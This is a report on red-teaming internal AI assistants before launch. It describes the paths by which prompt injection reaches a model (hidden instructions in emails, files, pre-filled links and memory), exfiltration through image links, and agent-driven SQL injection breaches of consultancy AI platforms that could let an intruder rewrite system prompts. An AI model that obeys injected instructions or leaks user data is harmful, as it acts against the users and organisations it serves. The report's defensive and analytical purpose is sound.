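# Adversarial testing of internal generative AI tools before launch

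## Internal AI assistants and the paths by which text reaches them

An internal assistant is a language-model tool that an organisation offers its staff. Employees use it to search company files, summarise email threads, draft documents and look up policies. Some organisations build their own on a commercial model, while others buy one, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside the email and document software they already run. Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means attacking such a tool, with permission, to find its failures before others do. Testing before launch lets the organisation fix or withhold the tool while no confidential data is at risk.

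Most of the security problems specific to these tools come from text. In conventional software, an attacker usually has to find a mistake in the code, but a language model takes instructions in ordinary prose, and an assistant with access to a company's mail and files processes a lot of text written by strangers.

### The parts of an assistant

The employee sees a chat page in a browser or in a side panel of a word processor. The page connects to a fairly ordinary web application through a programming interface (API), a set of addresses where the server accepts requests. The application keeps a system prompt, which is the standing instructions the operator gives the model before any user's question, such as to answer only from company documents. It connects to the language model, often on a supplier's servers, and to a document store with a search index. It also connects to email, calendars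 and shared files. A database holds accounts and past conversations, and logs record what the system did.

The model itself only turns input into output. The surrounding software does the rest, including fetching files, checking permissions and sending messages.

An assistant bought from a vendor can draw on text from many sources. Microsoft lists emails, files, chats, meetings, the web and user attachments among the sources for Copilot's answers. For employees with the add-on licence, access to work data is on by default.

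### One question, step by step

In an invented example, a buyer at a manufacturing company wants to end a haulage contract and asks the assistant how much notice the company must give. The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it fetches passages from a document store and adds them to the prompt so that the model can answer from them.

1. The buyer logs in and opens the chat page. If she came through a link, the link may have carried a question already filled in, and whoever made the link wrote that question.
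2. The application receives her question and loads the system prompt from a file, a settings page or a row in a database. An administrator wrote it, but anyone else who can change that file or row could have written it too.
3. The application adds earlier turns of the conversation and any stored memory, meaning notes that the assistant saved in past sessions. If she once had it summarise a web page, a note may descend from that page's text.
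4. An embedding model converts her question into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its meaning. The index compares this vector with the vectors of the stored passages, commonly by cosine similarity, a score from −1 to 1, and returns the highest scorers. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, took the top five in their experiments. The buyer's five might be two clauses that the haulier's lawyers drafted, an email from the haulier's account manager, a wiki page that any colleague can edit, and an old memo.
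5. The application joins all of this into one long prompt and sends it to the model.
6. The model may answer at once. It may also first produce a tool call, a structured request for the application to do something, such as opening the haulier's website. The application appends the result to the prompt, and the haulier's web page becomes input as well.
7. The chat page displays the answer and the database stores the exchange, which can return as history in a later prompt.

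Copilot follows much the same order. In Microsoft's description of its architecture, the software gathers material that the user has permission to see, adds it to the prompt, and sends the result to the model. Microsoft also limits the search index over company content by each person's role. The buyer in the example typed perhaps a dozen words of a prompt that could run to thousands of words.

### Input paths and ways out

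An input path is any route by which text or data reaches the model. The last column of the table matters most for an internal tool.

| Input path | Who may have written the text | Does the writer need a company login? |
|---|---|---|
| Typed prompt | The employee, or the author of something the employee pasted | Not for pasted text |
| Uploaded file | A job applicant, client, supplier or colleague | No |
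| Retrieved document | Colleagues, or outsiders whose files the company keeps | Only to write into the store directly |
| Email | Anyone who has an employee's address | No |
| Link parameter | Whoever made the link | No, because the employee's click delivers it |
| Tool output | The owner of a web page or connected service | Usually not |
| Stored memory | The assistant, from whatever entered earlier conversations | Not if outside text entered one of them |
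| System prompt store | Administrators | Yes, unless the surrounding software has a hole |

Links and memory are easy to overlook as paths to an assistant. Microsoft (2026) reported that businesses had put hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites, so that a visitor's assistant would remember the business as a source to trust or recommend. The instructions are in a pre-filled prompt, which the assistant processes as soon as the user clicks (Microsoft, 2026). These businesses wanted to promote themselves, but someone could use the same path to steal information. Connected tools pose a different problem. A tool may change after the user has approved it and then do things that its maker never declared, as Microsoft (2025) described in a post for developers.

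Data can leave by three main routes. The most obvious is the answer itself, if it contains something the reader should not see. The second is an image or link in the answer. When the chat page displays an image from an outside address, the browser sends a request to that address, including any confidential text in it. The programmer Simon Willison describes this as a common form of exfiltration, which means moving confidential data to someone who should not have it. The third route is a tool call that sends a message, writes a file or passes data to another service.

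### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, a user types instructions meant to make the model break its operator's rules. In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in content that the assistant reads, such as an email or a file. The US standards institute NIST (2025) separates the two by what the attacker controls. A direct attacker must be able to query the model, while an indirect attacker must control some resource that the model will take in. The person harmed by an indirect attack is often the user.

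Direct injection can be very simple. NIST notes that a user can sometimes get an assistant to reproduce database rows or passages of a PDF just by asking, even though the operator meant it only to summarise them.

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when people mostly pictured a user attacking a chatbot. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the indirect kind and demonstrated it against Bing's GPT-4 chat and against test applications of their own. Their list of delivery routes has aged well: web pages, emails, poisoned document collections, text that a user copies and pastes, and images. They also foresaw that an instruction could persist by getting into an assistant's memory, or spread from one mailbox to the next through an assistant able to read and send email. Hidden text need not even be visible to a person. As OWASP's *LLM01*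 points out, it is enough that the model can parse it. (OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks.)

### Why instructions and data arrive as one stream

NIST traces many of these weaknesses to applications giving the model data and instructions through the same channel. It compares the flaw to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks the comparison is dangerous because SQL injection can be fixed. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, he explains that programmers can send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text. A language model has no equivalent separation because it predicts each token (a word or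 piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, so he expects that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

Developers tag the parts of a prompt as system, user or tool output, and train models to give some tags more authority than others. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

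Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how role tags affect a model's internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role tags and trained small classifiers, called probes, to recognise each tag from that activity. They then ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening in the model gpt-oss-20b. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% on the reasoning probe, 83% when all tags were removed, and 85% when everything was placed inside user tags, so the style of the text affected the score more than its tag did. The probes also predicted how often attacks worked. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes found the least role confusion to 70% where they found the most.

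There is now a formal argument too. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider an ideal classifier that sees only the model's internal numbers and has to decide whether a piece of text came from the operator or from an outsider. If both origins are equally likely, its lowest possible error rate is

P = ½ (1 − TV)

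where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two origins produce identical distributions of numbers and 1 when the distributions never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, even the best classifier errs one time in twenty. For single tokens the overlap is certain, since "the" maps to the same numbers whoever wrote it. For the processed representations deeper in the network, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap, though the probe results make that a reasonable assumption.

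They conclude from this and two further steps that no defence working only inside the shared pipeline can guarantee that decisions such as calling a tool depend on the meaning of outside text and never on its encoding. The claim is narrow, because a model that followed every command it came across, in any encoding, would meet their standard and still be useless as a guard. The theorem also does not address how often attacks succeed. It is useful in practice because of the defences it exempts, which include a policy engine outside the model that decides whether a tool call may go ahead. An organisation can build such an engine without waiting for a new kind of model.

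New kinds of model may also help. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) trained two small models, of 4 and 7 billion parameters, to receive the system prompt and user input in separate streams. Without any security training, these models had a lower attack success rate (the share of test attacks that achieve their goal) on nearly every injection benchmark than single-stream versions trained on the same data. This is encouraging, but lower rates on benchmarks are far from a guarantee of security.

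### How often planted text arrives

Few prompt injection incidents have been recorded. Prompt injection again tops the list of risks that OWASP (2026) published in August, but it would have missed the top ten by raw incident counts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to defend against injection, so fewer clean exploits reach public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if most attempts failed.

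Attacks that use planted text might fail because the search doesn't retrieve it. Chang and colleagues put malicious text into 11 standard document collections and asked natural questions. The search never returned the planted text because legitimate documents always matched better. Once they tuned the text to a target question, it reached the top results nearly every time. So a tester who plants one crude document and sees nothing happen has mostly tested the search index. Some requests avoid this obstacle. When an employee asks for a summary of the newest email, that email enters the prompt, whatever it contains.

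### What is different about an internal tool

Builders of a public chatbot plan for abuse because it faces anonymous users from its first day. Direct injection is probably a smaller risk for an internal assistant, whose users are identifiable colleagues under contract, though a disgruntled employee or someone using a stolen account can still type anything.

The same trust justifies connecting the tool to far more confidential material than any public chatbot has access to. Copilot can open only what the signed-in user may open, which is a sound rule as long as the permissions are right. If someone once shared a salary folder with the whole company by mistake, few people would have found it by chance, but a search index can bring it up for anyone who asks about pay, with no attacker involved. Disclosure of sensitive information ranks second on OWASP's list, and for this risk the practitioners'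 ranking closely matches the incident record.

Copilot applies multifactor authentication and a company's rules about which devices may connect. These controls establish who is asking, but not who wrote the haulier's email. Once that email is in the prompt, an instruction inside it can operate with the buyer's access. Microsoft (2025), describing its defences against indirect injection, says the possible results range from theft of the user's data to unintended actions under the user's credentials. The company login limits who can type a question, change the system prompt or write directly into the document store, but outsiders' text still comes in through emails, uploaded files, links and web pages. The login can also fail because of a flaw in the web application around the model.

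### Four practices

Organisations look for these weaknesses in several ways, and people often confuse the names. A penetration test is a time-limited, authorised attempt to break into software and networks, usually within an agreed scope. On the buyer's assistant, it would probe the login, the API and the database, but might not test the model.

Red teaming, in the broad sense common in AI, means any authorized attack on the system, including one that uses a planted contract clause or a misleading email. It requires different skills from network testing. The NCSC suggests that testing these applications may call for techniques closer to social engineering, which means talking people into things.

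A threat model is a document that sets out what is worth protecting, who might attack it, which paths they might use, and what defenses are in place. A red team can use it to see that the wiki needs as much attention as the chat box.

The pre-launch security review consists of the checks a tool must pass and the sign-off it must receive before staff may use it with real data. The review may draw on all of the other work, and it has the same limits as that work. NIST cautions that evaluations capture a model's weaknesses at one moment and may underestimate what an attacker with more time, resources or luck could find.

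## What builders say about how they tested and launched their tools

The consultancy McKinsey has published a stage-by-stage timeline of how it built Lilli, an internal assistant that answers consultants' questions from the firm's research and case material. Most of the other accounts here come from governments, and some include more detail about security testing than McKinsey's.

### How McKinsey built Lilli

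According to McKinsey's *Building Lilli at the speed of change*, a small team built a proof of concept of Lilli in one week in March 2023. Erik Roth, the senior partner who led the project, recalls on McKinsey's podcast that only four people worked on it at first. The team used the proof of concept and a five-minute presentation to persuade the firm's leaders to invest in a full platform.

In April, a larger team spent two weeks planning. It held workshops and interviews, ranked the possible uses, and set up squads with equal numbers of technical and non-technical staff. The squads' areas included safety and security. In May, the team spent two weeks on technical decisions, weighing cost, scalability, performance, security and timing. It chose a ready-made language model hosted by a large cloud provider, and trained five smaller models of its own to identify what users wanted and make the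 answers more relevant.

McKinsey took about five weeks to build the minimum viable product, or smallest version worth testing, of Lilli, its internal generative AI tool. Then 200 alpha users, the first people to try the unfinished product, used it for three weeks while the team made changes. McKinsey began opening Lilli to the rest of the firm in July and reached all employees by October 2023.

*McKinsey unleashes internal generative AI tool for employees* reports that Lilli had more than 100,000 documents, case studies and playbooks to search across 40 knowledge systems. Much of this material was in PowerPoint, and McKinsey staff writing for Fast Company Middle East recall that the software could at first extract only about 15% of a presentation. They built their own tool, which could read over 85% of any document. That made Lilli much more useful, but it also meant that more of each file's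 contents could reach the model, including text that a person looking at the slides might not notice.

### What McKinsey's tests measured

The alpha test measured the quality of answers, which rose by 52% in one of the two week-to-week steps and by 32% in the other (two versions of McKinsey's timeline give the figures in opposite orders). If each figure compares one week with the week before, quality roughly doubled over the test (1.52 × 1.32 ≈ 2.0). For later features, the team also looked at how deeply users interacted with the tool. In a separate blind comparison, McKinsey had people score work done with and without Lilli for accuracy, richness of content and distinctiveness.

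McKinsey's *Five lessons from Lilli's development* describes two faults. Early in the rollout, the team changed how it split documents into passages for the search. The model then started giving made-up answers, and the team paused deployment to fix this. Separately, the model that interprets users' requests misread prompts because the developers had misjudged how consultants classify information. In a review afterwards, the team called for more quality assurance, clearer responsibilities and more frequent sign-offs. McKinsey admits that these changes slow development a little, but thinks they save time overall by reducing errors and rework.

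Roth says that "you can build faster than you can learn", because learning means waiting for people to use the product and respond. The team therefore slowed down and added users in waves. His remark applies even more to security, because users notice and complain about bad answers, but a successful data theft may go unreported.

McKinsey describes no adversarial testing in this account of Lilli's development. It mentions the safety and security squad, a data team that included legal and risk professionals, and a "relentless focus on risk controls and security from day one". McKinsey may have done adversarial testing before launch without reporting it. Firms have good reasons to keep security findings private, and McKinsey, which offers clients a version of Lilli's architecture, wrote this account partly to promote its work.

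### Why a user trial is not an attack

Alpha and beta tests (a beta test involves a larger group and a more complete product) show whether ordinary colleagues find the tool useful and reliable. If the buyer with the haulage contract had been an alpha user, she would have asked about the notice period and rated the answer. Even if an email from the haulier had contained a hidden instruction that sent contract prices to an outside address, the answer could still have been correct, and she might have given it full marks.

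Expanding a trial from 200 users to 45,000 gives a firm far more feedback on answers, but it doesn't test any attacks unless some of those users plant text in a file or try to open another person's records. A real attacker might do this during the trial, but the firm would then be dealing with a security incident rather than a test.

User trials help security in some ways. An employee may come across and report a file she should not be able to open. A small trial exposes fewer people's data if something goes wrong. An organisation can also include security specialists among the early users, as the US State Department did.

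### StateChat

The *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026) covers security more fully than the other accounts. It is a guide for other agencies based on the department's chatbot, StateChat. About 150 people tried the alpha version over several weeks, including cybersecurity staff, AI specialists, staff from governance offices and enthusiastic users. They gave feedback on logins, resistance to cyber threats and everyday functions.

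Several cybersecurity teams examined whether the system could safely handle sensitive information in realistic work. The department's independent evaluators covered ten categories of risk. A "Blue Team" from the Bureau of Diplomatic Security supported adversarial testing. (In security, a blue team normally defends a system, but this one had a part in attacking it too.)

This work helped StateChat obtain a conditional authority to operate, which let development continue into beta. Over the next five months, the number of users grew from 150 to 8,000. Authorisation at the High level under FISMA, the federal information security law, took about a year. The department accepted the extra work because StateChat could otherwise have used only non-sensitive material. In Nextgov's *State’s AI chatbot journey started with collaboration* (2024), an official argues that bringing in security early speeds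 up a project.

The alpha version offered little to attack. Each user had a single conversation, which the system deleted after 24 hours, and the tool had no connections to internal systems, so nobody could yet test an attack through a diplomatic cable or SharePoint file that the assistant retrieved. But users immediately showed strong demand for document upload and links to the department's data, and the High authorisation made it possible to add cables, SharePoint content and internal reports.

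The user trial created demand for input paths that the alpha version didn't have. The department repeated its functional, performance and user tests for each major prototype release, and the functional tests included checks of security controls. Later rounds may well have covered the new paths, but checking this would require a list of the paths tested in each round.

### Redbox and Pair

The UK's Redbox exists in two versions. The original came from the Incubator for AI, a central government team, and was in alpha by January 2024, according to a minister's reply in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The science and technology department, DSIT, published a transparency record for it in April 2025. DSIT disclosed that Redbox had undergone penetration testing, that two technical bodies had evaluated it, and that the data protection officer had signed off the impact assessment.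 It did not disclose the scope of the penetration test or the findings. The team typically released a new version more than once a week, so the version tested would soon have been out of date.

Redbox's design removed some risks. It treated links as plain text and did not follow them, ignored images in uploaded files, and did not search the internet. A user could still upload a supplier's document containing hidden instructions, but those instructions could not make Redbox search the web for more text.

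The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) built its own version from the open-source code. Dennen and Chernbumroong (2026) recall in *From Redbox to DBT Assist* that joint workshops, a staff secondment and shared code got it running in one month in 2024. Before the trial, DBT completed its internal risk process and got approval from its data protection and cyber teams. DBT mentions no penetration test or red teaming in its record.

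DBT tested retrieval intensively to make sure that the search returned only relevant information, and as a result set a cosine similarity threshold of 0.65. The threshold keeps out irrelevant text, but not hostile text tuned to match a likely question, like the text that Chang and colleagues planted.

DBT's version also drew on live searches of Wikipedia, which almost anyone can edit. This gave strangers a way to feed text into the tool that the central version lacked, so even a thorough test of the central Redbox would not have covered DBT's version. Because the two tools shared a name and much of their code, an approver could easily assume they also shared a security record.

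Singapore's Pair began as an add-on for Microsoft Word. Five people built it at a hackathon run by Open Government Products, a government technology team, according to the team's *Pioneering AI Solutions for Public Good*. Mothership (2023) described a month-long effort and reported that selected agencies would get an early version within two months. In *Implication if civil servants use ChatGPT*, the minister Janil Puthucheary told parliament that the government would evaluate a pilot before deciding how to extend the tool. He also cited an agreement with Azure OpenAI, the model provider, to keep government information confidential.

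That agreement limits what the provider may do with the data, but it doesn't protect against instructions hidden in a file. That risk became more relevant as Open Government Products added document upload to Pair in 2024 and later connected it to SharePoint and web search. Pair's evaluation suite, Pair Rome, checks the quality of answers for Singapore's public officers.

### The accounts side by side

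The table gives each build time as the builder described it. The times are not quite comparable, because a team that installs existing code has less to build.

| Assistant | Build time | Users in the trial | Data allowed | Security checks disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lilli | About five weeks, after a one-week prototype | 200 in alpha | The firm's internal knowledge, over 100,000 documents | A security squad; no adversarial testing described |
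| StateChat | Several weeks of alpha, five months of beta; authorisation took about a year | 150 in alpha, 8,000 by the end of beta | Sensitive but unclassified | Several cybersecurity teams, independent evaluators and adversarial testing |
| Redbox, central version | Not stated | About 2,000 by February 2025, in beta | Up to Official Sensitive | A penetration test, without findings |
| Redbox, DBT version | One month, from existing code | About 200 | Up to Official Sensitive | Approval from the cyber team; no penetration test or red teaming mentioned |
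| Pair | About one month for the first version | About 11,000 within two months | Up to Restricted and Sensitive Normal, by a later account | A confidentiality agreement and policy approval |

The figure for Pair's early users comes from Open Government Products' *Pair*, and the data limit comes from GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency. "Official Sensitive" marks UK government material that needs extra care but is less sensitive than Secret.

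StateChat had the longest preparation and the most documented security testing, while the tools built in a month had the least. Five accounts can't establish that building faster led to less security testing, particularly when the organizations had different reasons to publish. The State Department wrote a manual for other agencies, in which security testing is an obvious subject, while McKinsey wrote about adoption and transformation.

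Limits on the data a tool may handle also matter less than they seem to. They determine how much harm a leak could do, but a tool approved only for routine material can still read a hostile email.

### Why builders hurried

McKinsey says it wanted to give colleagues a safe way to use language models as soon as possible because ChatGPT was attracting attention quickly in early 2023. Governments had a similar motive. The Cabinet Office had banned ChatGPT, and DSIT says that before Redbox, civil servants had no language model they could use with Official Sensitive material. GovTech presents Pair as a way to keep confidential data out of commercial platforms.

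In December 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) opened DHSChat, its internal chatbot, to about 19,000 headquarters staff and to pilot users in ten agencies, as Boyce (2024) announced in *DHS's Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools*. DHSChat was meant to let staff work with information that they could not put into a public tool, according to Government Executive's *DHS launches internal GenAI chatbot to leverage non-public data* (2024). The following year DHS prohibited commercial chatbots and told staff to use internal ones, as CDO Magazine's *Homeland Security Restricts Employees from Using Commercial AI Systems* (2025) reported.

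This is a serious argument for speed. If an organisation takes a year to approve an assistant, some of its staff will probably spend that year pasting confidential text into public chatbots, so delaying a launch for testing creates a security risk as well as an inconvenience.

However, none of these builders estimates how much pasting their tool prevented, and an assistant connected to 100,000 documents can reveal material that nobody chose to paste. The need for a safe alternative justifies quickly launching a simple tool that takes typed questions and perhaps a few uploads, much like StateChat's alpha. That need is a much weaker reason to connect email, shared files and web search before testing those connections.

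Pressure also came from DBT's senior leaders, who wanted to find out whether the free code from the central team would be useful to their staff. At the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs buildings and purchasing for the US government, a chatbot had been in development for several months when the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body, accelerated its rollout. FedScoop, citing Wired for this account, adds that the same body eventually wanted to use the chatbot to analyse contracts and procurement. When GSA launched the tool in March 2025, it described it as "early stage" and asked staff for feedback. GSA then evaluated the chatbot, using logs from the first five weeks to study how people used it. The evaluation also covered what held them back and whether they wanted training.

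GSA did have a body for reviewing risk. Under its *Artificial intelligence compliance plan*, an AI Safety Team assesses proposed uses, including their risks and legal compliance. This review can stop a bad idea, but unlike an attack test, it examines a proposal rather than the working system.

Later buyers have been able to spend more time on testing. In August 2026, the Pentagon added a version of ChatGPT to its approved tools for unclassified work after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). The military already had other approved AI tools by then, so the wait did not leave staff without one.

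### How far to trust self-reports

The builders' accounts are reasonably good evidence of the order and speed of events. Builders have little reason to invent a three-week alpha test, and outside reports support some of the figures. For example, Smith (2026), in *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout*, gives the same numbers for StateChat's alpha, beta and authorisation.

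The details are less certain. McKinsey's timeline lists 500 users for the beta and 5,000 for the minimum viable product. Roth remembers launching to about 2,500 colleagues, and the company told CIO Dive that around 7,000 had access shortly after the announcement. These numbers may describe different weeks. StateChat's dates are harder to reconcile. Nextgov reported in September 2024 that teams were overseeing alpha testing, but Smith says a survey that began in August 2025 came after a year of use across the department. Those dates leave no time for a five-month beta.

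McKinsey's stated aims were good answers, wide adoption and security. It measured the first two but published no measure of security, such as the share of test attacks that succeeded.

The accounts are weakest on what the tests covered. DSIT's one sentence on penetration testing could describe a few days spent on Redbox's login and database, or a broad attack that included uploaded files. StateChat's adversarial testing might likewise have concentrated on typed prompts or on the network. A published list of the input paths tested, with the date and the version, would resolve most of this uncertainty and reveal little to an attacker.

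Builders also publish few findings, and those they do publish are probably not typical. McKinsey described the change in document splitting, a fault that it noticed and corrected, and that makes a good lesson for clients. A security flaw is more embarrassing to admit, and dangerous to describe until the team has fixed it. Builders are therefore likely to report quality problems more often than security problems, whatever the true proportions.

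The accounts also don't show which requirements, if any, were waived. DBT lists the assessments its team completed and the approvals it received, but the public record would look the same if an approver had accepted a known weakness or postponed a test until after launch. For StateChat, readers at least know that the first authority to operate was conditional.

Lilli is the only case here with a later finding from outsiders. CyberMaterial's *McKinsey fixes AI system after hack* reports that in 2026 the security firm CodeWall used an automated agent to get into Lilli's production database in under two hours. McKinsey had kept adding to Lilli after 2023, so the flaw may be newer than the launch, and the breach does not establish what the original testers missed.

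## Breaches through the software around the model

In early 2026, CodeWall, the startup that broke into Lilli, attacked tools at the three big strategy consultancies, McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and Bain. It described the attacks in *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse* and *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform*. Each time, it used an AI agent, a language model set up to probe software and choose its own next steps. The agent started with little more than the target company's name.

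In all three cases it got in through ordinary software, such as web addresses, logins and databases, without having to trick an assistant with a prompt. The dates and figures below come from CodeWall.

| | McKinsey's Lilli | BCG's X Portal | Bain's Pyxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent found the flaw | 28 February | 12 March | 12 March |
| CodeWall told the firm | 1 March | 12 March | 17 March |
| Firm closed the way in | 2 March | 14 March | 18 March, with all repairs done by 19 March |
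| CodeWall published | 9 March | 31 March | 13 April |
| Way in | An endpoint without login that had a database injection flaw | An endpoint that ran database queries without login | A password in public web code, then a database injection flaw |
| Reachable | 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files, 57,000 accounts | 3.17 trillion rows, including job histories and pay | 159 billion rows of consumer purchases, 9,989 AI conversations |

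### How the agent got into Lilli

McKinsey had left the documentation for Lilli's endpoints, the addresses where the application accepts requests, open to anyone on the internet. This leaked no confidential data by itself, but it gave the agent a list of more than 200 endpoints, 22 of which did not require a login.

One of the 22 wrote employees' searches to a database. The programmers had guarded the text of each search against SQL injection in the standard way, by keeping it separate from the SQL command. But each request also contained field names, which label the pieces of text, and the application copied these straight into the command. The database's error messages gave the agent hints about how the command was built, and after 15 attempts the agent was receiving live data.

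*McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* (D'Angelo) explains that the standard separation does not protect the names of tables and columns, so programmers need another safeguard for those, usually a fixed list of accepted names. Edward Kiledjian, a security analyst who had no part in the test, considers the attack technically plausible. He points out in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026) that most testing tools examine the values in a request and ignore the field names. That would explain why ZAP, a widely used free scanner, missed the flaw when CodeWall ran it.

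The agent then used a second flaw. Part of the application returned a record to anyone who supplied its identifier, without checking whether they were allowed to see it. CodeWall says this let the agent read individual employees' search histories.

The day after CodeWall's email, McKinsey made all 22 endpoints inaccessible, blocked public access to the documentation and took its development environment offline. Requiring a login on the one faulty endpoint would have kept outsiders from reaching the injection flaw.

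### Why writable system prompts matter

Lilli's system prompts were in the same database, and CodeWall says the flaw let its agent write to the database as well as read it. A system prompt is included in every conversation it governs, so anyone who can edit it can change the advice every user gets. A planted document is less powerful because it affects only the questions for which the search retrieves it.

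Suppose the buyer with the haulage contract worked for a company that stored its prompts this way. An intruder could change the assistant's standing instructions so that it misstated notice periods, without altering the contract itself. If the buyer checked with a colleague who also relied on the assistant, the colleague would get the same wrong answer and seem to confirm it.

CodeWall lists other possibilities, including skewed financial models, confidential details slipped into text that consultants pass on to clients, and the removal of the assistant's rules on what to refuse. It does not report changing any prompt.

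Later accounts overstated this finding. CodeWall counted 95 configurations of prompts and models, but DHInsights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey's AI platform in two hours* (2026) and Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) reported 95 writable system prompts. As Kiledjian notes, CodeWall published no evidence of the limits of its agent's privileges, and a database can let an account write to one table but only read another. Write access to the prompts is plausible, but the only public evidence for it is CodeWall's own claim.

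CodeWall also claims that a changed prompt leaves no log trail. Kiledjian calls this too absolute, since a company may log database changes or keep earlier versions of its prompts. Those records help only if someone checks them.

Keeping prompts in a database is sensible because editing a row is quicker than releasing new software. Teams can keep most of that speed and still protect the prompts. The part of the application that serves ordinary users only needs to read them, so its database account should not be able to write them. Jon Iwry, who wrote the Wharton commentary, recommends versioning, integrity checks and a way to roll back unauthorised changes. He also suggests asking after any breach whether someone altered the model's behaviour, and whether earlier answers need checking again. Earlier answers matter because a firm can fix the vulnerability within hours and still have months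 of bad advice in circulation.

### X Portal and Pyxis

The flaw in X Portal, BCG's site for data and AI tools, exposed a data warehouse more than an assistant. BCG had also left its interface documentation public, covering 372 endpoints. One of them ran any database query sent to it, so the agent did not need an injection flaw. CodeWall says the warehouse held employment and purchase data that BCG had licensed from other companies, along with the names of 399 BCG staff matched to the cases they worked on. The agent also had write access, so an intruder could have falsified figures that BCG bases its advice on, with much the same effect as editing a prompt.

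BCG declined to comment for CodeWall's post. According to Rankiteo's *Bain & Co vulnerability exposed by hacker a month after McKinsey* (2026), an automated summary of a Financial Times report, BCG said it had fixed the problem within hours and that the warehouse was isolated and held anonymised, public data. The claim about the data is hard to reconcile with a list of named employees. CodeWall sent its first notice two days before the repair, but BCG may have counted from the detailed evidence, which CodeWall sent on the day of the repair.

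Pyxis is closer to an internal assistant. OODA Loop's *Bain & Co vulnerability exposed by hacker a month after McKinsey* reports that part of Bain's private equity practice uses it to assess companies. Its chatbot answers questions about billions of consumer purchases. Some clients' employees use it too. Bain had left a username and password in code that the site sent to every visitor's browser, and the agent found them within 18 minutes. Once logged in, it found an injection flaw in another endpoint and reached 11 databases.

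The stored conversations included questions that food brands' employees had asked about their rivals. CodeWall also reports finding 36,869 login tokens, which work like temporary passwords, in an activity log. These tokens were valid for a year. Any logged-in user could read the chatbot's system prompt, which ran to more than 18,000 characters and described Bain's methods and the layout of its databases. Letting users read a prompt is less dangerous than letting them change it, but this one would have shown an attacker where to look for data.

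According to the website AI Directory, Bain said it had investigated immediately, brought in outside specialists and added protections. Bain also said that Pyxis was separate from its core client systems and stored no proprietary data, according to Rankiteo's summary. Bain disputed CodeWall's account of the breach's scope.

### What was reachable, accessed and taken

Data is reachable if an intruder could have read it, accessed if the intruder did read it, and taken if the intruder kept a copy. Kiledjian criticises CodeWall for blurring these distinctions.

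The large figures for Lilli describe what was reachable. An intruder can count the messages in a database without reading any, and CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof of how it arrived at 46.5 million. The number is believable, though. CodeWall says Lilli receives over 500,000 prompts a month. At 500,000 a month, Lilli would have received 16 million prompts in the 32 months from July 2023 to February 2026, or 32 million messages if the database also stored a reply to each. Heavier use or messages generated by automated assistants could account for the rest. The 57,000 accounts outnumber McKinsey's roughly 43,000 employees, so they probably include people who have left.

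The claim about the 728,000 files needs more caution because CodeWall said it had accessed a list of file names, according to the Financial Times article *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*. A person close to McKinsey told the newspaper that the firm stored the files themselves separately and that they were "never at risk". CodeWall says direct download addresses were also available. If those addresses worked without a login, the files were reachable, but CodeWall does not report opening any of them.

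CodeWall says the agent received live records, including an employee's identifier, and read search histories. It says it looked only at what it needed to confirm the flaws and their extent. CodeWall told the Financial Times that the agent stopped trying to access files once it had found the problems. There is no public evidence that the agent copied data in bulk.

McKinsey (2026) said in a statement on 11 March that its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found "no evidence" that the researcher or any other unauthorised third party had accessed client data or confidential client information. Most of CodeWall's account could still be true, because its totals describe what could be accessed rather than what was. McKinsey's statement also does not cover employees' accounts or the system prompts.

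The assurance about other intruders depends on McKinsey's logs, and McKinsey did not disclose how far back they went. If they covered only a few months, they would contain no evidence of an earlier break-in. Kiledjian also considers the nine days between discovery and publication short for a full forensic review.

People who retold the story both overstated and understated the breach. The consultancy Milliman wrote of the agent "pulling out 46.5 million chat messages", which describes data the agent could reach as data it stole. OECD's *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data* (2026), an AI-generated summary, stated flatly that the breach had compromised no client data, when McKinsey had reported only "no evidence" that it had. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* (2026) is more careful and uses "reportedly" and "allegedly" where they are needed.

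### Would testing before launch have found the flaws?

A red team testing only through Lilli's chat box would almost certainly have missed these flaws. Its members would have logged in as employees and typed questions, whereas CodeWall's agent bypassed the chat page and sent requests directly to endpoints. D'Angelo calls the breach a failure of ordinary application security. His opinion is somewhat more credible because his company, Promptfoo, makes tools for testing AI and would have had more to gain from calling it a failure of the model.

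A penetration test of the web application would have been the right tool, and McKinsey's policy called for one. The firm's *Information Security Program Overview* (2025) describes design reviews, code reviews and penetration tests before a product goes live, and periodically afterwards. It also describes a principle of denying all access by default, which is hard to reconcile with 22 open endpoints. But the overview is a general policy and doesn't show what anyone tested on Lilli.

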